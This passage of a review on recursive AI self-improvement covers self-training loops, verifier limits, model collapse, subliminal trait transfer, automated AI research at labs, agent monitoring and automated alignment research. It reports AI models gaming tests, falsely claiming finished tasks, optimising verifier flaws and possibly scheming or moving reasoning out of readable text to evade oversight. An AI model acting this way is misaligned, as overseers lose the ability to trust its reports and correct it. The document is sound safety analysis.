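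The number of edits can also make review difficult. People can review the 80 agents of one experiment, but a company with thousands of agents that each rewrite their skills every day would have to leave most of the reviewing to other models, which may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also warn that repeated self-editing could make an agent's code steadily more complex and harder to understand.

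Reverting to an old version works well only if that version still suits current conditions. In the permission experiments, the original program was a safe fallback because it asked for permission every time. After a different change to the rules, every stored program failed, and the only safe option was to pause until a new one passed. Restoring the code also does not undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as sending messages, changing files or giving another agent a skill.

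The strongest safeguards are therefore those the agent cannot edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, and suggest a permanent component that could evaluate and halt the rest of the agent. Such a component would also need sources of information that the agent cannot alter, as the removed markers show.

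## Models trained on data they generate or select themselves

A self-training loop changes the model's parameters, whereas the self-editing agents above change only the code around a fixed model. The model generates text, an evaluator scores it, and the training software trains the model on the highest-scoring text. The updated model then starts the next round.

### Solutions that pass a check

Later methods of this kind follow the pattern of STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model writes step-by-step solutions to problems with known answers. The software keeps the solutions that end in the right answer, trains the model on them and repeats the process. If the model solves 300 problems out of 1,000, training on those 300 solutions may enable it to solve 350 in the next round.

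The check looks only at the final answer, so it also accepts lucky guesses based on wrong reasoning, as Chen and colleagues point out in their survey. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Scoring each step avoids this but takes more work.

Training can become unstable even when a reliable test checks the model's output. Chen and colleagues describe work by Lin in which a model learned to program by reinforcement learning against a reliable pass-or-fail test. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose, then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods for limiting parameter changes did not prevent this. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), stopping training early recovers part of the lost accuracy, but there is still no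 unified explanation of why such loops degrade.

### Models that also set the problems

In self-play, the model writes the problems too. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that acts as both proposer and solver, with tasks made from a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the solver may have to work out that 5 gives 11, find an input that gives 11, or write the program after seeing a few inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter checks the result.

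The loop can start from a single trivial program, as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, and the proposer earns its reward for tasks of moderate difficulty, because the solver learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves.

A code interpreter cannot check answers to most tasks. R-Zero, a successor to Absolute Zero, treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct, but this method does not work for essays. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge, a model that scores each answer. In every round, the challenger learns to write tasks on which the solver scores badly, and the solver then learns to score better on them.

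The judge is trained too, on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. One kind of pair ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. The other ranks an answer assembled from answers to sub-questions above one written in a single attempt, an idea borrowed from iterated amplification. The table gives average scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

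| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks | Where it levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.9 | 9.6 | |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | Peaked at round 2 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | Peaked at round 2 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | After about round 3 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | Still rising at round 10 |

Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as learning from "zero data", but its judge started as a published model already trained on preferences between answers. R-Zero did not use such a model. With the judge frozen, J-Zero keeps about two thirds of its lead over R-Zero on checkable tasks and a little under half on open-ended ones. Training the judge accounts for the rest and seems to have kept the scores rising.

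The labels that trained the judge were not very reliable. When Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, it preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of pairs in the first round, and did not prefer it in more than half until the fourth. Its agreement with the labels on the other kind of pair fell from 88% to about 66% as the tasks became harder. The loop still improved, perhaps because the labels for the two kinds of pair were unreliable at different times.

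In other results from 2026, gains also usually stopped after two or three rounds. The gains in *π-Play* (2026) flattened after the second round. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's average on mathematics fell from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 by round five. A version designed to keep the problems varied reached 52.6 at round five and was still improving. *Tool-R0* (2026) found that smaller models converged within a few rounds, while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer.

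Problems written by people still have a small advantage. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the 30-billion-parameter agent in *Explorer-Zero* (2026) completed 59.7% after self-play, compared with 62.7% after reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), the learner starts with random parameters and trains only on the output of programs that a second model writes. The learner's predictions of natural data still improved steadily with more computation.

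### Models that write their own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, have a model write its own training material and, in some tests, choose the settings for training on it. They call each such package a self-edit and the system SEAL. It has two nested loops:

- In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. It then trains on the list and answers questions without seeing the passage.
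- In the outer loop, the software trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to the best answers.

The inner loop uses LoRA, a low-compute training method that adds small matrices to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The table shows the percentage of questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered correctly.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
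|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes, without the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With 200 passages, most of the improvement came from having the model write notes. The outer loop added only 2.8 points, compared with 7.3 for a single passage. After two rounds of the loop, the model's notes produced better results than GPT-4.1's, and further rounds added little.

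Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on grid puzzles from ARC-AGI, where a self-edit specifies how to vary the examples and how long to train. After the outer loop, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct solution, up from 20%. The test used eight puzzles that the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with well-chosen settings.

SEAL comes closer than STaR to strict recursive self-improvement, because its outer loop improves how the model writes its next update. But people still decide how the updates work. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, though in practice it consists of training data and a few settings.

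Two problems make it hard to run SEAL continuously. As the model learned one passage after another, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones. SEAL also needs questions with reference answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself while the passage is in its context, but a model that misread the passage would then put the same mistake into both its training data and the test questions and answers.

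### Why the evaluator sets the limit

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how much depends on the evaluator. Suppose it passes 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. If a share g of the proposed changes is good, the share of good changes among those it accepts is

0.9 g / (0.9 g + 0.1 (1 − g)).

If an evaluator accepts 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, about 69% of accepted changes are good when 20% of proposals are good. When only 5% of proposals are good, that share falls to about 32%, even though the evaluator is no less accurate. Good proposals probably become rarer as a system uses up the easy improvements, so a loop can improve the system at first and later make it worse. If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, this happens once fewer than 10% of proposals are good. To keep 69% of accepted changes good when only 5% of proposals are, the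 evaluator would have to accept only about 2% of bad changes.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator's errors are random. But a model in training can learn to produce whatever the evaluator wrongly accepts, so the 10% may grow. *Veritas* (2026) describes this as the loop optimising the verifier's flaw. Most tasks from real use have no verifier.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the illustration. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. A filter admitted a program to the training set only if it ran twice with the same output. The model's reward for its predictions depended either on the true output or only on how many of its 16 attempts agreed.

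With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under every combination of rewards tested. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% every time. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. When it was rewarded for matching the true output, the training set filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the solver had no stable answer to learn.

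Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than the design of the reward. That may be right for this kind of task, but their filter runs the code, so even the solver rewarded for agreement had some outside check. The result also depends on the environment. In a toy language where every program has exactly one output, a solver rewarded for the true output did not collapse without the filter, although it did not improve much.

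They then let a fraction of the rejected programs through, using agreement as the reward. The accuracy figures below are for new problems of the same kind.

| Rejected programs let through | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

Theory for a fixed set of problems predicts that a model keeps learning as long as the evaluator passes good work more often than bad. In the experiment, the model collapsed even though the filter passed all the valid programs and only 40% of the invalid ones. In self-play, bad tasks that enter the training set also influence which tasks the model proposes next, so errors lead to more errors.

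The gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks gave an early warning that test scores did not. At a 5% leak, the gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. At a 40% leak, the model failed almost completely at the task it was training on, but its average score on a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so an overseer who watched only that average would have missed the failure.

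### The verification hierarchy

Chen and colleagues arrange evaluators in a hierarchy, from the most reliable at the top to those that apply to the most tasks at the bottom.

| Evaluator | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Covers few tasks |
| Execution | Running a program against tests | Wrong programs can pass |
| Learned judge | A model that scores essays | No better than the judge, and open to gaming |
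| The model's own signals | Confidence, or agreement between its answers | The easiest to game |

In the surveyed papers, the strongest self-improvement came with strong evaluators. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The effect of the evaluator is also hard to separate from that of the subject matter, because strong evaluators exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where experiments are quick and cheap.

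The survey attributes three failures to weak verification: self-confirming loops, diversity collapse and model collapse. In a self-confirming loop, the model and its evaluator share the same errors, so training most strongly rewards the mistakes the model is most confident about. In diversity collapse, the proposer keeps generating a narrow range of problems that earn a reward, and the solver runs out of new things to learn. The survey lists Lin's programming runs under diversity collapse, but those runs collapsed even with a sound test, so better verification would not stabilize every loop.

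In the Mirror Loop experiment, which the survey describes, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step at round three restarted progress.

The hierarchy may also explain why choosing research directions is so hard to automate. A program can check whether an experiment ran or a score went up. But it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking, and no test can settle that sooner, so a loop would have to rely on a learned judge or the model's own confidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of choosing directions and that of verification are the same problem. If so, progress in judging work that nobody can check would be a better sign of approaching autonomy than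 another benchmark score.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of what they had learned and then degenerate. Sampling alone is enough to cause this loss. If one document in a thousand mentions a fact and a model generates a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none mentions it. In that case, the next model's training data lacks the fact, and no later generation can recover it from that data.

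In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models over five generations, each only on unfiltered text from the one before. A control model trained for just as long on human text. After five generations, perplexity on real text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

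Few developers would train this way. Work that Gupte and colleagues cite suggests several ways to prevent collapse, such as keeping the real data and adding synthetic text to it, or filtering and verifying the samples. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that models degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. They conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that nobody needs to run one. The minimum amount of outside information needed to prevent degeneration is unknown.

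This also explains how self-play "without data" can work. Absolute Zero's loop uses no human text, but the interpreter's checks give the model outside information that it could not reliably have worked out alone.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering works only if the problem shows in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and other researchers reported an effect called subliminal learning, where the problem doesn't show. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained only on these numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

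The researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and others have found it in small open models. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. The effect probably occurs because two models with the same starting parameters respond to training in similar ways. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its parameters move towards the teacher's, including those behind the liking for cats.

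In a self-training loop, the teacher and student nearly always share a starting model. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has picked up a bad habit. The developer returns to a clean earlier version and retrains it on the faulty model's best work, after removing every example of the habit. The habit could still come back. A person reading the number sequences would find nothing to delete, so the developer has to test how the student behaves or use a teacher from a different base model.

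It is uncertain how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, training all of a model's parameters would carry less risk, but a system like SEAL, which uses LoRA for its updates, would still be exposed. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation on the models where the effect was most reliable.

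### How long interpretability findings last

A researcher who has identified the features of one version of a model needs to know whether those findings apply to the next. To test this, Gupte and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned dictionary that RouterInterp also uses, for each original model and applied it unchanged to all five later generations.

The old dictionary got worse and worse, compared with the controls, at reconstructing the internal vectors of the models trained on their own output. In Gemma, an early layer hardly changed, a middle layer changed moderately and a late layer changed a lot. Late layers tend to represent more abstract concepts, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

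Training the dictionary further on each new generation restored most of the reconstruction quality, but not always the usefulness of single entries. In Pythia, classifiers limited to the one, two or five most relevant entries still did worse than in the control, while classifiers that used the whole dictionary did about as well. The information was still there but had spread over more entries.

A rotation, like those that Saha and colleagues studied, can have this effect. For example, if one entry represents how legal a text is and another how angry it is, a rotation could replace them with their scaled sum and difference. The reconstruction would be just as good, but neither entry would mean "legal" any more. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the old labels still apply. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind once the dictionary had adapted, so the damage is not inevitable.

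These are small models with one training run each, and training on nothing but unfiltered output is an extreme case. Gupte and colleagues also measured only the damage beyond what training on human text causes, so their main figures do not show how quickly ordinary training makes a dictionary out of date.

Evidence from ordinary training is more encouraging. Dictionaries built on a base model usually work on its chat version. Studies of circuits found that further training largely reuses and refines existing mechanisms, such as the one that tracks which object is where. But most of this work covers a single change to a model, whereas a self-training loop makes many. It also doesn't show whether an existing probe, such as a deception detector, would keep working without retraining.

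An old dictionary can still help detect when a model has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen dictionaries to measure how far a model's internal vectors have moved. A developer could do the same after every round and repeat the full analysis when the dictionary's error passes some limit. The Pythia result suggests also rechecking the few most important features by deleting them to see whether the behaviour still changes as expected.

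Developers could also restrict the training. For a model that matches images with text, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) proposes a penalty on changes that the existing dictionary of features cannot express. This might keep the dictionary valid for longer, but self-training is meant to produce new abilities, and some of those may need features the dictionary lacks.

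## AI systems that do AI research

AI systems that do the research for the next model can change the training procedure, the architecture and the tests, whereas a self-training loop repeats a procedure that people designed. This is the recursive arrangement closest to Good's machine that designs better machines, although people still set the goals.

### The stages of the work

A cycle of AI research has six stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, judging the result and deciding whether to build on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, both from 2026, describe how far AI agents have got with each stage.

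| Stage | What agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Very little (high-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write) | Set the research priorities |
| Designing | Propose experiments within a given problem | Choose the problem and the measure of success |
| Coding | Write more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges | Direct and review |
| Running | Watch training runs and track down faults | Step in when an agent gets stuck |
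| Judging | Review code and score results against a fixed measure | Decide which results to trust |
| Deciding | Suggest next steps | Decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy |

An ordinary user can now have an AI system carry out the middle stages of AI research on its own. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system, in one general prompt, to train the largest language model it could. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for a better model, it tested various improvements. The resulting model was poor, which is unsurprising given how little computing power a single user gets.

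The middle stages are the most automated because a program can usually check the result. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training runs.

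A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point, and a separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Pooling the two sets would put the best model ahead in roughly 42% of cases, but nobody knows what mix of good and bad choices a normal week contains.

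### AlphaEvolve, a closed but narrow loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, automates almost the whole cycle for one kind of problem. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores any version. Gemini models then edit the program, building on an archive of earlier versions as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve usually revises a program other than its own code.

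As Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out, some of AlphaEvolve's programs help to train the Gemini models it runs on. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It also found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power.

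These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but they create only a weak feedback loop. If each round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, and the easiest savings probably come first. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said each turn of the loop takes months.

Every target also had a good evaluator. Engineers can replay past workloads to test a scheduling rule, and they can time a multiplication and check its answer. Much of the work of building a model has no such test. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

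AlphaEvolve is close to the best case for oversight because people choose the targets and decide what to deploy, and engineers can read the code it produces. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule to a neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug it.

### What the laboratories count

Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, and more than 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code. If an agent writes a long program where an engineer would have written a short one, both figures rise even though the research moves no faster.

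In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure meant to capture more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the upper levels:

- At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a general prompt while a person supervises.
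- At AL5, AI identifies the problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it alone.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

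"Leads" is easy to misread, since a person still chooses the task at AL4. The jump from 1% to 26% may also make the change look larger than it was. If many tasks were just below the threshold for AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to that level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges two further problems, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

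OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts all running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end add a full workday.

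OpenAI also reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Those tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition, so the intern evidently still needs a lot of help. Unlike the intern, the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

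Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Outsiders therefore cannot compare companies on these measures.

### Has AI development become faster?

These counts don't measure how quickly AI is improving, but asking staff is one way to find out. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

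METR was more critical of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such things hard to judge. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

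METR's investigation, published in November 2026, suggests that such an acceleration has begun. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase is probably due to AI.

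This is the best evidence so far, and it is newer than Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5 times, which Mowshowitz cites from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. But other things also changed between the two periods it compares. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a little more than 50%. At the bottom of METR's range, the effect would be even smaller.

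Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the speedup would help competitors go faster too, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a fair reason, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

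Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. McCandlish, summarizing the same report, points to a large remaining obstacle. METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

In a July 2026 experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and these authors may have been hard on work that departed from their own, though they were also the people best placed to notice a shallow answer. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun similarly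 says that efforts to have models train and improve other models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

AI agents can speed up a laboratory's research even if none of them can do good research alone and the papers they write by themselves are rejected. For example, people might supply the ideas while agents carry them out ten times faster.

### When better software speeds up its own improvement

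In a survey described in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. A simple model from the economics of innovation makes the conditions explicit. Let A be the level of AI software, for example how much capability a laboratory gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research effort. The model assumes that

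growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

If a fixed number of human researchers do all the work, growth slows as A rises. If AI does the research, better software also increases research effort. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β. The table shows results for λ = 0.6.

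| β | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | After ten doublings, the next one takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | Half as long as the first |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | As long as the first |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | Eight times as long as the first |

A fairly small difference in β therefore separates acceleration from slowdown, and researchers have to estimate β from a short history in which people did nearly all the work. In the table's accelerating case, software would improve a thousandfold before the doubling time halved, which is less sudden than the word "explosion" suggests. A larger gap between λ and β would make the acceleration much faster.

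The main objection to the model is that research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need computing power. Suppose effort combines labour L and computing power C equally, so that R = L^0.5 × C^0.5. If only labour rises in proportion to A, the exponent on A falls from λ to λ/2, or 0.3. With β = 0.5, each doubling then takes 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as long as the last, so a case that was accelerating now slows down.

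Better software partly addresses this objection, because it lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. That may not be enough, because the results of small experiments do not always hold for large models.

People can become a bottleneck in the same way. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of the work that has not sped up limits the overall speedup. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole becomes about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the whole would be only ten times faster. Anthropic has already found that human code review slows its engineers down.

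METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted this part of the analysis. In the model, this finding would be a sign that β is low or that computing power is not yet scarce.

### More work than people can review

Removing a bottleneck in human review would make research faster, but it would also remove a check. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor examined each action before it took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

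Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand were flagged. People therefore read roughly one transcript in one to two million. This amount of human review can work if the automatic stages miss very little, but people cannot tell how much those stages miss by reading 50 transcripts a week. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant known violations or have people read a random sample of transcripts that no monitor had flagged.

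The quality of the work raises a similar problem. Anthropic uses Claude to review every proposed change to its code, and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The existing checks had missed those bugs, so Claude's review is a useful addition, but it would still have missed the other two thirds.

AI also does much of the measuring. Copies of Claude judge how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, whether Claude's coding sessions succeed, and whether its suggestions are better than a researcher's. OpenAI uses an agent to classify its agents' successes. If these AI judges overrate work that resembles their own, the companies will overestimate both their progress and their ability to supervise it.

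A research agent is also well placed to do damage. Sarma and colleagues point out that such agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later models.

The research then makes earlier safety findings out of date. Gupte and colleagues had to retrain their feature dictionaries as a model changed, even though its architecture stayed the same. An automated researcher can change the architecture too. If it optimizes only for performance at a given cost, it may add extra loops, or share attention data between loops, even if this moves more of the reasoning out of readable text. To discourage this, the developer would have to include readability in the evaluator, but agents might then learn to pass that test without keeping the reasoning readable. A successor trained on its predecessor's output may also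 inherit traits that nobody can see in the data.

### Handing over the safety research as well

Many researchers hope to use the same agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. In April 2026, Anthropic tested this by giving a group of Claude agents the problem of supervising a strong model with a weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings.

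The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60% on a task and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

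This result is striking because the agents designed every experiment. However, if the two people each worked a forty-hour week, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem as they did. People also chose the problem and the score, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents were very good at raising a proxy score for alignment, but it is much less clear that they improved alignment itself.

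Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this difference could become catastrophic. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

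P(agent N + 1 is not scheming | evidence).

If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys agent N + 1, which then helps to assess agent N + 2. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are honest and do not sabotage the work, but still expect errors that nobody detects.

The argument rests on a distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgement is systematically wrong. Developers cannot test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so alignment researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. Judging how much those substitutes reveal about the real system is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

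Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors by AI would be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones people tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes no person would make, such as revealing to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". They produce more research than people can check carefully, and people may not be able to understand some of their arguments.

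There is some evidence for the underlying tendency. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of cases. People caught these errors, though, and the paper has no experiment showing that AI errors in alignment research get past reviewers more often than human errors do.

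### Ten papers with one assumption

The strongest part of the paper is about how evidence adds up, because it applies even if every result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scheming and not scheming are equally likely at the start. If the theory is right, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result for an honest model and a 40% chance for a scheming one, so ten independent reassuring results would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model produces reassuring results just as often as an honest one. The probability of scheming after ten reassuring papers is then about 9%. A thousand more reassuring papers would hardly lower it,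 because they would all depend on the same theory.

Agents that can write a thousand papers in a week add little safety unless the papers depend on different assumptions, which is unlikely if copies of one model write them all. The sources of error can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes invalid at the same time.

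Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such judgements. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to hard ones, but they can confirm that it has only if they have a way to judge the hard tasks. Or they could split a hard task into pieces that people can check, as in debate or recursive reward modelling. Some pieces would still call for judgement, and the existing methods do not explain how to recombine pieces whose uncertainties are connected.

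The paper's less pessimistic suggestions seem practical. One is to test agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ends, so the right answers are known. Another is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people can examine closely, and to score those experiments by how well another agent can use them to predict the original findings. This would leave people with less to review, but it might also discard the most important result.

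Anthropic's experiment does not contradict this, since it used a clearly defined score that people had chosen. Bowkis and colleagues describe this kind of work as an early stage, in which people still make the important judgements. They expect more trouble when agents also start to invent the scores, because a flaw in a score affects all the research that optimises for it.

Conitzer goes further and calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. Once people hand over the research and stop taking part, the system they hand it to is either aligned or it isn't, so building that system was their last alignment work. This is correct for a complete handover, but it is a weaker objection to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which people review an assessment at each generation. The first system in that plan would also need to be only slightly more capable than systems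 those people already understand. But Conitzer doubts that people could keep up with a fast process, and if they approve whatever the AI recommends, they have already handed over the research.

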